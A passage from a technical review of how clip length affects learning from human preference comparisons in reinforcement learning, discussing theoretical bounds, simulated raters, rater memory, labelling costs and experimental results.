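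Assmus, Zhang and Ying tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps, in intervals of 5, with six watching budgets, from one sixteenth to twice that of their main experiment. The main budget works out at 90,000 steps per update, or an hour of video at 25 steps a second, and training took 100 updates. Averaged over 4,000 runs, the best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

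A program, not a person, calculated each preference from the task's true rewards. To account for what would happen after a clip, it used the rewards that the robot went on to collect in the same run. Those rewards vary by chance from run to run, but they aren't consistently too high or too low, as the proof allows a rater's guesses to be. The method also multiplies one probability ratio for every step of a clip, which tends to make long clips noisier for reasons unrelated to raters. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern, in which larger budgets favour longer clips, better than the explanation in the second term.

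### Dividing an episode into labelled segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments of equal length and study how much faster an agent learns when each segment gets its own label. They measure this by regret, the total reward that the agent misses during learning compared with the best possible behaviour.

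The analysis covers two kinds of label. A binary label is a thumbs up or down, and the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's partial return. A sum label gives the partial return plus noise.

With binary labels, the limit on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H \, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size. In their simulations, with $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is about 3.5 for 20 segments of five steps each. For a single label on the whole episode it is about 72 billion. The regret of their algorithms did grow explosively as $m$ fell from 20 to 1, though it can't grow without limit, since an agent can only miss so much reward in a given number of episodes.

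The cause is the flat part of the logistic curve. Two short segments with partial returns of 1 and 1.5 get a thumbs up 73 and 82 percent of the time, so a moderate number of labels is enough to tell which is better. If both segments are ten times as long and have partial returns of 10 and 15, both get a thumbs up more than 99.99 percent of the time. The labels then show that both are good but give almost no information about which is better.

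With sum labels, the number of segments makes hardly any difference. More segments give the agent more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out when the agent estimates an episode's total reward. In the simulations, regret rose only slightly as segments got longer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to large tasks in which the reward depends on a list of known features, and also allows segments of unequal length. Each segment then adds a penalty that grows exponentially with its length, so a few long segments can greatly weaken the performance guarantee, which is best when all segments are the same length. In simulations with 24-step episodes, regret generally rose as segment lengths became more uneven. It is still unknown whether a better algorithm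 could benefit from unequal segments. The theory also leaves out the possibility that raters might find a complete attempt at a task easier to judge than a segment cut at a fixed time.

These results are a good argument for short segments, but applying them to comparisons of clips requires some care. More segments mean more labels, so Du and colleagues aren't comparing short and long clips at equal labelling effort. Twenty labels per episode take far more clicks than one, even if the viewing time is the same.

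A comparison also depends on the difference between two partial returns, which can be small even when both clips are long. The curve becomes flat only when one clip is much better than the other. The rater can then easily pick the better clip, but the answer doesn't show how much better it is. A program can avoid many such pairs by choosing clips that its current reward function scores about equally.

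The exponential factor also assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. A rater who judges by the average reward doesn't become more certain just because a clip is longer, and the evidence for duration neglect suggests that many people judge more like this. For them, the curve wouldn't flatten with length, and much of the theoretical case for short clips would disappear.

### One label for many steps

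The credit problem is another reason to prefer short clips, and it doesn't depend on how the rater's certainty changes. A choice between two clips of $L$ steps gives at most one bit of information about $2L$ rewards. A rater who watches 10,000 steps can compare 500 pairs of 10-step clips but only 100 pairs of 50-step clips, and with the longer clips the credit for each answer must be divided among 100 steps instead of 20.

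How much this matters depends on how the program uses the answers. The sum-label result shows that an agent can learn well without knowing exactly which steps earned the reward, as long as it can estimate the totals of whole episodes. Most preference-based methods, however, train the agent on a separate reward for each step. *PAWS* argues that training on single steps when the labels cover whole segments makes it much harder to work out which actions deserve credit. Its method instead updates the agent with scores for whole segments, and this worked better than existing methods in simulated robot tasks. With such a method, a designer could probably use somewhat longer clips, though people would still give fewer answers per hour of viewing.

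### Adding a rater who forgets

None of these theories models the rater's memory. The rater in *SP3O* may misjudge what happens after a clip ends but remembers the whole clip perfectly. The only disadvantage of longer clips is that the rater sees fewer of them. This disadvantage disappears with enough viewing time, so the best length grows without limit as $N$ increases.

The omission of forgetting could be serious, because a rater with recency bias gives the least weight to the first step of a clip, which counts most in the bound. *SP3O* discounts the future from that first step, so the last steps count least.

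A third term, $M(L)$, can represent the error from forgetting:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\nu \;+\; M(L)$$

Nobody has proved a bound of this form for human raters, but adding $M(L)$ would either shorten the best clip length or leave it unchanged. $M(L)$ is zero for a single step and grows with the length of the clip, so it increases the penalty for each extra step. The benefit of each extra step, less guessing about the future, stays the same.

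Suppose forgetting adds 0.01 to the error for every step after the first, and the other values are as before. The best length then falls from 23 to 19 steps for $N = 10{,}000$ and from 36 to about 25 for $N = 100{,}000$, and it never exceeds about 30 steps, however large the budget. The 0.01 is invented, but the best length has a ceiling whenever forgetting adds a steady amount per step, because $M(L)$ doesn't depend on $N$.

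The actual ceiling depends on how quickly $M(L)$ grows, which probably differs between people and tasks. If memory fades over about 20 seconds, $M(L)$ should be almost flat for clips of one or two seconds, so the original bound would be fairly accurate for them. It would become misleading somewhere above ten seconds. For a peak-end rater, a clip's length matters less than what happens in it. $M(L)$ could stay near zero through a minute of steady walking and then jump when the robot falls.

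## Tests of clip length with simulated raters

Nobody has measured how quickly errors from forgetting grow with clip length. The obvious experiment is to train agents on clips of several lengths and repeat each training run, because results vary by chance, but this requires many answers from raters. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) needed 9,000 answers to compare three lengths, with 300 from each of two simulated raters in each of five runs per length. Their human raters took just under half an hour to answer 200 queries. At that pace, people would have needed about 22 hours for this small experiment.

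Researchers therefore usually test clip length with scripted teachers. Lee and colleagues, who built the B-Pref benchmark around such programs, also point out that a scripted teacher answers from a known reward function, so experimenters can score the trained agent with that same function. They can't do this with a human teacher, whose reward function is unknown.

### How a scripted teacher compares two clips

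A scripted teacher doesn't watch a video. It reads the true reward of every recorded step, adds up the rewards in each clip and picks the clip with the higher sum. The B-Pref version can also imitate some human habits:

1. If both sums are below a threshold, it skips the query, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. If the sums are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the two scores multiplied by a constant, $\beta$.
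4. With probability $\epsilon$, it then reverses its choice, which imitates a slip of the finger.

A clip's score is the sum of its rewards unless the teacher is myopic. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the higher-scoring clip. The ideal teacher, called Oracle, always picks that clip and never skips a comparison, declares a tie or makes a mistake.

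The rule for ties can affect a comparison of clip lengths. B-Pref's tie-giving teacher rates two clips as equal if their total rewards differ by less than 10 percent of the agent's current average total for a clip of that length. The threshold per step is therefore the same at every length. But the average reward per step usually varies less between long clips than between short ones, so long clips probably produce more ties and fewer informative answers.

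### Single steps against longer clips

The early evidence favours longer clips. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) introduced a method in which the agent first explores without any reward, so that the teacher has varied behaviour to compare. They tested it on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and found that longer segments worked better than single steps, averaged over ten runs. They usually used 50-step segments for such tasks, and set their budgets by the number of queries (400, 700 or 1,400) rather than the amount of footage.

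The proposed explanation is that longer segments give more context for learning the reward. But context can't have helped the simulated teacher, because it has the exact reward for every step. It can't have helped the fitted reward function either, because that function scores each step using only the current state and action.

Long clips have two other advantages that could explain the result. First, an answer about two 50-step clips carries some information about 100 steps instead of two. Second, longer clips can show how *large* the rewards are. Suppose standing is worth 0, shuffling 1 and striding 10. An ideal teacher that compares single steps reveals only this order, so its answers would be the same if shuffling were worth 9. With two-step clips, its answers can differ. A clip with two steps of shuffling loses to a clip with one step of standing and one of striding if shuffling is worth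 1 (2 against 10), but wins if shuffling is worth 9 (18 against 10).

Knox and colleagues, whose simulations include clips of 1 to 20 steps, prove that single-step clips can leave the reward undetermined. Even with unlimited answers based on partial return, a program isn't guaranteed to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The guarantee also fails when answers contain no random errors, as is the case with an ideal scripted teacher.

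### Two experiments from 2026

Adikari and colleagues compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps on a version of HalfCheetah with two conflicting teachers. One favoured fast running, and the other favoured slower movement that saves energy. Each teacher answered 300 queries for each clip length. Agents trained on the shorter clips improved faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 training steps. Those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

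The early lead makes sense if short clips ease the credit problem. The later plateau may reflect how little of the recorded behaviour short clips cover. All the clips came from an initial recording of 100,000 steps. With 50-step clips, 300 queries, each comparing two clips, can cover up to 30,000 of those steps, but with one-step clips they cover at most 600.

Adikari and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs about which the reward function was most uncertain, which helped only a little. They conclude that how much behaviour each query covers matters more than which clips it contains. This conclusion fits their data but doesn't separate clip length from the total amount of footage, since a thousand short clips can cover as much behaviour as twenty long ones.

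Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found much less difference between lengths. Their method first studies five million recorded steps without any rewards and learns a compact description of what the agent could do. It then uses the teacher's comparisons to find the behaviour in that description that best fits the preferences. They tested four clip lengths on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with these average scores:

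| Task | 200 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 962 | 951 | 937 | 874 |
| Stand | 980 | 982 | 987 | 978 |
| Run | 504 | 497 | 491 | 495 |
| Flip | 606 | 806 | 665 | 758 |
| Average | 763 | 809 | 770 | 776 |

They had expected longer clips to do better. They think the differences were small because walking and running are repetitive, so even a short clip shows most of what matters. But the averages obscure a clear trend in walking, where scores fell at every reduction in length, by 9 percent in all. Scores for flipping varied without any pattern. The results for 200 steps average five runs and the others only three, so the flipping scores may be weak evidence about the effect of length.

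The method may also make clip length less important. Yang and colleagues average the rewards over each clip instead of adding them up, so long clips don't reach the flat part of the logistic curve the way they do in the theory by Du and colleagues. The method has also already learned so much from unlabelled recordings that the raters' answers add less information.

Repetition can't help in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, such as PointMass, which Yang and colleagues also used. In PointMass, a point moves through a four-room maze to a goal. Many 25-step clips showed only a fragment of a path, with no clear sign of progress towards the goal. Yang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to these weak signals and to a shortage of recordings near some goals.

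### Fixed queries and fixed footage

Adikari and colleagues fixed the number of queries, and Yang and colleagues appear to have done the same, with a standard number of 2,000 pairs. This favours long clips, because the teacher judges far more behaviour for the same number of answers. If the total amount of footage were fixed instead, short clips would have the advantage, because the teacher would give more answers.

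In the HalfCheetah experiment, 300 comparisons of 50-step clips use 30,000 steps of footage. The same footage would allow 15,000 comparisons of single steps. Single steps might still do worse with that many comparisons, but the experiment doesn't test this, because the teacher gave only 300 answers at that length.

The Walker results also look different when viewing time is taken into account. Comparing 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips would mean watching almost nine hours of video at 25 steps a second, while 25-step clips would take 67 minutes. The agents scored about the same on average with either length, which is a good argument for short clips. In nine hours, the teacher could instead compare 16,000 pairs of 25-step clips, which might well make up for the lower walking score.

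A second set of results from Yang and colleagues suggests the variety of footage also matters. To match the data available to other methods, they made 2,000 pairs from only 400 clips of 25 steps, so each clip appeared in about ten pairs. The average Walker score was 699, compared with 776 when the 25-step clips came from the full recordings. Most of that gap comes from the erratic flipping task, but the walking score also fell, from 874 to 787.

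Unlike the other experiments, *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying) held the footage fixed, and it found that the best clip length rose with the budget.

For human raters, neither footage nor the number of answers is the right thing to hold fixed. The real cost is their time, which includes both watching and deciding:

$$T = N\left(\frac{2L}{f} + c\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, $L$ the clip length in steps, $f$ the number of steps shown per second and $c$ the time it takes to decide. The factor of 2 applies when the two clips play one after the other. If deciding takes five seconds and clips play at 25 steps a second, a rater can compare about 710 pairs of single steps in an hour, 510 pairs of 25-step clips, 400 pairs of 50-step clips or 170 pairs of 200-step clips. Shortening clips from 50 steps to one therefore gives less than twice as many answers, while lengthening them to 200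 steps, or eight seconds, reduces the number of answers by more than half.

### The myopic teacher

None of these length experiments uses a simulated rater that forgets earlier steps. B-Pref includes one, the myopic teacher, which gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, but each group of tasks uses a single clip length. Clips are 50 steps long in two walking tasks and 25 steps long in two tasks where a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into place. Because the tasks and clip lengths change together, the results can't show whether myopia does more harm in longer clips.

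Lee and colleagues changed one feature of the ideal teacher at a time and compared the resulting agents with agents trained on the true reward. Agents learned fairly well from the ideal teacher and from those that skipped queries or declared ties. On Quadruped, they learned better from the teachers that skipped queries or declared ties than from the ideal teacher. Agents often did badly with Mistake, a teacher that reverses 10 percent of its answers, and with Stoc, which follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ($\beta = 1$).

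Lee and colleagues plot the myopic teacher's results but don't include that teacher in either group when they discuss the plots. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who introduced *RIME*, a method for filtering out wrong answers, also single out Mistake as especially harmful. Myopia was therefore probably not the most damaging flaw, though this is weak evidence of how much harm it did.

That is surprising at first, because the myopic teacher could easily make more errors than Mistake. Suppose the rewards of different steps were independent and followed a normal distribution. The correlation between the myopic score and the plain sum would then be

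$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t}{\sqrt{L \sum_t w_t^2}},$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the two would disagree about which clip is better in a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of comparisons. That works out at 9 percent for 10-step clips, 20 percent for 25 steps, 29 percent for 50 steps and 40 percent for 200 steps.

Rewards at different steps of a walking task are far from independent. If a robot walks equally well throughout a clip, the myopic teacher makes no error. Its errors also tend to occur when the two clips have similar total rewards. The Mistake teacher reverses obvious choices as often as close ones, and a wrong answer to an obvious choice distorts the learned reward function much more. So the myopic teacher may have done little damage because the tasks were steady. The result would then be weak evidence about tasks with sudden events.

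Researchers still simulate unreliable raters in these ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses myopic weights, while Adikari and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use random errors. Adikari and colleagues reversed up to 15 percent of answers, which did little harm. Random errors can realistically imitate people pressing the wrong button, but they affect every part of a clip equally, so they can't imitate forgetting.

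### What a perfect memory leaves out

The ideal teacher adds up 200 rewards as accurately as it adds up two, so long clips don't make its answers less accurate. Their only possible disadvantages are the credit problem and, with a fixed viewing budget, fewer answers. Short clips don't reduce its accuracy either, because it looks up the reward instead of guessing what happens next. So these experiments leave out what a human rater gains from context and loses by forgetting. They measure how well a program learns from clips of different lengths when the answers are equally good at every length.

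A simulated rater that sums the task's reward can be a poor stand-in for people. Yang and colleagues checked two sets of human comparisons, based on 100-step clips of a robot hand turning a pen, against the task's own reward. The answers contradicted the reward 60 percent of the time in one set and 55 percent in the other. Guessing would contradict it about 50 percent of the time, so forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the result. The raters may have cared about something the reward didn't measure, or the reward, which is sparse in this task, may have been a poor guide to which clip looked better.

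### A simulation that could test the trade-off

Scripted teachers could still test the trade-off if their accuracy depended on clip length. To simulate forgetting, the teacher could gradually shift weight from the clip's average to its peak and end as clips get longer:

$$S_L(\sigma) = (1-\lambda_L)\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t \;+\; \lambda_L\,\frac{r_{\text{peak}} + r_L}{2}, \qquad \lambda_L = 1 - e^{-(L-1)/(f\tau)}$$

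Here $r_{\text{peak}}$ is the reward of the most extreme step, $r_L$ is the reward of the last step, and $\tau$ is the time in seconds over which memory fades. Each step has weight $(1-\lambda_L)/L$, and the peak and the last step each get an extra $\lambda_L/2$. For a one-step clip, $\lambda_L$ is zero, so the teacher makes no memory errors. With $\tau = 20$ seconds and 25 steps a second, $\lambda_L$ is 9 percent for a two-second clip, 39 percent for a ten-second clip and 86 percent for a 1,000-step episode.

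To simulate missing context, the teacher should choose less reliably when clips are very short:

$$\beta_L = \beta_{\max}\big(1 - e^{-L/(fd)}\big)$$

If $d$ is half a second, $\beta_L$ reaches 8 percent of its maximum for a clip of a single step, 86 percent for one second and 98 percent for two seconds. These values are only starting points, so the experimenters would have to vary both $\tau$ and $d$ over a wide range.

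The experiment would need four teachers:

- The ideal teacher, as in the existing experiments.
- A teacher that lacks context in short clips but never forgets.
- A teacher that lacks context in short clips and forgets in long ones.
- A copy of the second teacher that also reverses some answers at random, exactly as often as forgetting changes the third teacher's answers at the same length.

The fourth teacher helps separate the effects of forgetting from those of ordinary noise. If agents do worse with the third teacher than with the fourth, the damage comes from errors that consistently favour striking moments and good endings. If they do equally well, existing methods for handling random errors may be enough.

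Each teacher would compare clips of eight lengths, from one step to a whole episode, in a steady task such as walking and in one with sudden events, such as pushing an object to a goal. The experimenters would do this three times, once with a fixed number of queries, once with a fixed amount of footage and once with a fixed amount of rater time. Ten runs for each combination would make 1,920 training runs, about half as many as Assmus, Zhang and Ying used for their length experiment.

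In the walking task, the third teacher should do about as well as the second, because the peak, the end and the average are nearly the same. In the task with sudden events, forgetting should make the best clip length shorter. If it doesn't, even for small values of $\tau$, designers can mostly ignore memory when they choose clip lengths. If the best length changes a great deal with $\tau$, the next step is to measure $\tau$ in people comparing clips of agents.

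## What labelling projects with human raters found about clip length

A scripted teacher can look up the reward of a clip of any length, so it can't show how long a clip must be for a person to understand it. Christiano and colleagues had to find that out in 2017, when they hired contractors to compare clips. They settled on one to two seconds, and several later projects have used similar lengths.

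### How Christiano and colleagues chose their clips

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used robot clips that lasted 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 time steps depending on the task. Its clips of Atari games lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Christiano and colleagues also looked at other clip lengths, and describe the results briefly, without figures. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth began.

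The rule makes sense if the aim is to save raters' time. If clips are shorter than the rule sets, raters spend nearly as long on each pair but see less. If clips are longer, each extra second of footage takes more of their time and teaches the program less than the seconds before it. This argument doesn't depend on raters' memory, and Christiano and colleagues don't report whether people judged longer clips less accurately.

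"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" contrasts its use of short clips with two earlier systems that asked people to compare whole runs. Its experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested single-step clips on the robot tasks. Agents trained with them did much worse and would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. But a program supplied the 700 labels, as one did in the later PEBBLE test of single steps, so the result doesn't show that people judge single frames badly. The paper's evidence about people is a brief remark that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

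The comparison between human labels and a program's labels at the same clip length is a better guide to how well people coped. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task they were better, because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. So missing context, forgetting and accidental wrong answers together reduced the value of the labels by at most about half. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40 percent fewer program labels. These figures are rough, because each human result comes from a single training run.

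The exception was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, whereas the agent trained on the program's answers eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the game's real reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. That seems plausible, since the value of a hop depends on which cubes have already changed colour and where the enemies are heading.

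### What the contractors had to do

Contractors had to play the Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips because, according to the instructions, it's often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips alone. Playing first provides context and takes little time. Spread over 1,000 answers, five minutes adds 0.3 seconds to each, while making every clip a second longer would add at least a second.

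Contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw in the clips. They had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. If the agent had died just before the clip began, they could treat the clip as average play, but if they saw it die, the clip was definitely bad. Moving the cut by a few frames could therefore change the right answer.

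In two tasks, the instructions covered how to combine the moments of a clip. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a red dot, contractors were to rate an arm that was near for a while and far for a while as worse than one that stayed at a middling distance throughout. They had a similar rule for judging how well a double pendulum stayed upright. A rater who followed the peak-end rule would favour an arm that starts far away and finishes on the dot, contrary to these instructions. Christiano and colleagues don't report whether the contractors managed to follow the Reacher rule.

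### What an hour of rating buys

The earlier formula for rating time assumed that the two clips play in turn. Suppose instead that both clips in a pair play simultaneously, that the rater needs a fixed start-up time of $s$ seconds per clip to understand it, and that each second of clip length $d$ adds one second. Then

$$\text{answers per hour} = \frac{3600}{2s + d}$$

The figures below are illustrative. With $s = 1$ and clips of 1.5 seconds, the formula gives about 1,000 answers an hour, which matches the estimate by Christiano and colleagues that 5,000 labels take about five hours. The last column is for a task that takes longer to understand. Speed varies between projects, and the human raters in *LEMUR* took almost nine seconds per answer.

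| Clip length | Answers per hour ($s = 1$) | Footage judged per hour ($s = 1$) | Answers per hour ($s = 2.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1,440 | 24 minutes | 655 |
| 1.5 seconds | 1,029 | 51 minutes | 554 |
| 4 seconds | 600 | 80 minutes | 400 |
| 10 seconds | 300 | 100 minutes | 240 |
| 60 seconds | 58 | 116 minutes | 55 |

With a one-second start-up time, lengthening clips from 1.5 to 4 seconds breaks even if each answer is 1.7 times as useful. A four-second clip has 2.7 times as many frames, so if longer clips help more per clip but less per frame, its answer is between 1 and 2.7 times as useful. That range includes 1.7, so the 2017 findings don't settle which length is better. With the longer start-up time, the break-even point falls to 1.4, which makes longer clips a better choice for tasks that are hard to understand.

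The table probably makes half-second clips look better than they are, because raters took extra time to make sense of very short clips. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing short clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states. If a pair of half-second clips also takes 3.5 seconds to judge, cutting them so short has no benefit.

Cost was another reason to keep clips short. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one training run cost about $25. At the pace in the table, 5,000 labels for ten-second clips would cost about $120.

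This matters less when a method needs only a few answers. In 2017, teaching the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips took 900 queries. Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to teach it the same skill with 50, showing people one-second clips. At the pace in the table, 50 comparisons of ten-second clips would take ten minutes, so a project like this could use much longer clips if they led to better answers.

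### Clip lengths in later projects

Later projects have used a wider range of lengths. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) used 1.5-second clips in a study of clips that are hard to tell apart. For *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers labelled clips of two to four seconds from a large collection of standard tasks. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) used 20-step clips to test whether people favour the later stages of a task, and found that they do. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used clips of up to 200 steps.

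| Study | Year | Clip duration | Task | Raters | Reason given for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 1.5 seconds; 1.7 seconds | Simulated robots; Atari games | Contractors, and an author for two robot tasks | Shortest length at which rating time grew linearly |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | 2021 | 1 second | Simulated robots | The authors | None |
| Mu and colleagues | 2024 | 1.5 seconds (50 steps) | Walking and running robots | The authors | None |
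| Yuan and colleagues | 2024 | 4 seconds (200 steps); 3.3 seconds (50 steps); 2 seconds (40 steps) | Walking robots and mazes; robot hand and driving; Atari games | About 100 crowd workers | None |
| Luan and colleagues | 2025 | 20 steps | Robot arm opening a window | Human labellers | None in the main account of the test |
| Kharyal and colleagues | 2026 | Up to 200 steps; 50 steps | Hopper; Reacher | Eight participants | 50 steps too short to judge Hopper; much longer clips harder to learn from |

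Fifty steps lasted 1.5 seconds in the videos Mu and colleagues used but 3.3 seconds in the driving videos from Yuan and colleagues, because the frame rates differed.

In Yuan and colleagues' project, Qbert agents trained on crowd workers' answers about two-second clips averaged about 11,300 points, compared with 8,200 for agents trained on a program's answers and 11,000 for agents trained on the game's own reward. The agents also learned from recordings of a fairly good player, and the raters were told to play the game for at least ten minutes first and to prefer the clip that scored more, so the result shouldn't be credited to the extra third of a second in the clips.

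They also measured how accurately crowd workers labelled clips, using a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips, and five crowd workers labelled 100 each under three conditions. Accuracy was lowest when the workers saw only a description of the task. It rose when they also saw five worked examples with explanations, and rose again, to 98 percent agreement with the experts, when the project discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of test clips. The last step partly removes poor judgements instead of improving them, but people can judge clips of this length well in some tasks. The rules helped by ranking reaching the finish, crashing and leaving the road above everything else, since one such event often decides the answer and a rater can easily remember it for three seconds.

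Other instructions from the same project concern duration and endings. If two walking robots both nearly fall, raters should prefer the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further. Raters therefore have to attend to duration, which people tended to neglect in the film and pain experiments. When a robot hand turns a pen, raters should prefer the clip in which the pen ends up at the target angle. If the ending strongly influenced their choice, they would be doing what the designers asked rather than making a memory error.

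Yuan and colleagues fitted two versions of a reward function that provide some indirect evidence on whether raters weigh all moments equally. One version added up the reward of each step. The other, built on a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), could give some steps more weight than others and take earlier steps into account. Yuan and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on three groups of robot tasks, which makes nine average scores for each version. The weighted version did better in eight of the nine cases with the crowd workers' answers, but in only four with answers from a program that adds up rewards.

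That is roughly what we would expect if people give some moments more weight than others, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the weighted version captures key events as human raters do. But the scores are averages over only three training runs, and some of the gaps are tiny. The advantage could also come from taking earlier steps into account. The scores don't show which moments the raters favoured, so they aren't evidence of a recency effect in particular.

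### Why Kharyal and colleagues used 200 steps

Kharyal and colleagues asked participants to rate clips one at a time, on a scale of their own choosing, instead of comparing pairs. The clips came from Hopper, a task in which the agent has to keep hopping forwards without losing its balance. Episodes can last up to 1,000 steps, but the researchers capped clips at 200 because 50-step clips were too short to judge properly and much longer clips tend to be harder for reward-learning methods.

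Contractors in 2017 had judged Hopper from clips of 1.5 seconds, no more than 60 steps. The difference probably lies in the question. The 2017 contractors had to say which robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker, and a person can see that in a second or so. Kharyal and colleagues described a ladder of behaviour to their participants:

- The robot falls over immediately.
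- It stands briefly and then falls.
- It manages one hop.
- It makes several hops in a row without falling.

Raters can recognise the top rung only if the clip is long enough to show several hops. Yuan and colleagues used 50 frames a second for Hopper, so 50 steps last one second and 200 steps last four. The shortest usable clip therefore depends on both the robot and what raters have to judge.

For Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues kept 50-step clips because an episode has 50 steps. Participants saw everything the arm did, so they could tell whether it stayed at the target, reached it several times, touched it once or never got there.

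Hopper episodes stop early when the robot fails, so bad clips were often shorter than 200 steps, while longer clips usually showed better hopping. Raters could have used a clip's length as a clue, and the last frames of a short clip would usually have shown the failure. We can't tell from the ratings how much people relied on the length or the last frames. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so because an early ending would give the agent information about the task.

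The human ratings produced useful reward functions. Hopper agents reached an average return of 1,410 with the new method and 724 with an older method, both trained on ratings from the same people. This compares learning methods, so it doesn't show that 200-step clips work better than clips of 50 or 500 steps. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they could replay clips as often as they liked and skip any they were unsure about.

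### Hard to tell apart or hard to remember

People can also choose the wrong clip because the two look almost the same. Mu and colleagues tested this by grouping pairs of clips by the difference in their true rewards and labelling 60 pairs from each group themselves. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. With 60 answers, a match rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the trend is more reliable than the match rate for any single group. They knew the tasks well, so they probably did better than ordinary raters would.

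Choosing the pairs on which several fitted reward functions disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes this problem worse. Mu and colleagues show that these tend to be the pairs with similar rewards. Suppose that each function estimates a clip's total reward with a random error of standard deviation $c$, and that the true totals of the two clips differ by $\Delta$. The variance of the predicted preference across the functions is then approximately

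$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

Here $\mu$ is roughly the average predicted chance that the better clip wins. The product $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest when $\mu$ is one half, which happens when the two totals are equal. With $c = 2$, the variance is about 0.13 for equal totals and 0.05 for totals that differ by 4. The program therefore most often selects the pairs that people find hardest to compare. This assumes that the errors are equally large for every clip. In practice, the functions' predictions may also differ for unfamiliar behaviour that people can easily judge.

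*S-EPOA* addresses this by training the agent on a range of distinct skills before collecting feedback. The program then favours pairs from skills with different estimated rewards, while still including uncertain cases. In a second human test, with 20 labels per run and three runs per method, people's answers matched the true reward more often on these pairs than on pairs chosen by three other methods. All the clips were still 1.5 seconds long, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

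Forgetting can't explain the pattern in the first test either, because clips of the same length produced more errors when the rewards were closer. Even a rater with a perfect memory would struggle to choose between two robots running at almost the same speed. These errors probably do little harm, like the myopic teacher's mistakes on close pairs.

Longer clips should make small, steady differences easier to see. If one robot runs at 2.0 metres per second and another at 2.1, the faster one is 15 centimetres ahead after 1.5 seconds and 60 centimetres ahead after 6. But longer clips also give people more time to forget a stumble at the beginning. A project that measured only overall accuracy at each length could miss this memory loss, because accuracy could still rise. The accuracy tests by Mu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues each used only one clip length, so they can't separate the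 two effects.

A better test would put the same half-second stumble near the beginning of some clips and near the end of others, with enough footage afterwards to show that the robot recovers. Raters would compare each clip with one in which the robot walks equally well but doesn't stumble. If stumbles are just hard to see, raters should miss early and late ones equally often. If raters see the stumbles but forget them, they should miss more of the early ones, and the gap should widen as clips get longer.

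With clips of 3 and 10 seconds, this makes four conditions. If accuracy is 85 percent in three of them but 75 percent for early stumbles in long clips, about 450 comparisons per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. At the pace assumed above, with a one-second start-up, that is a little over four hours of rating. A real study would need somewhat more, because answers from the same person aren't independent, but it wouldn't need to train any agents.

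## What raters infer beyond what a clip shows

A rater who prefers the clip with the better ending may have forgotten how it began, or may be making a reasonable forecast of what happens next. For example, a robot that ends a clip one step from its goal is about to reach it, and a robot that ends off balance is about to fall.

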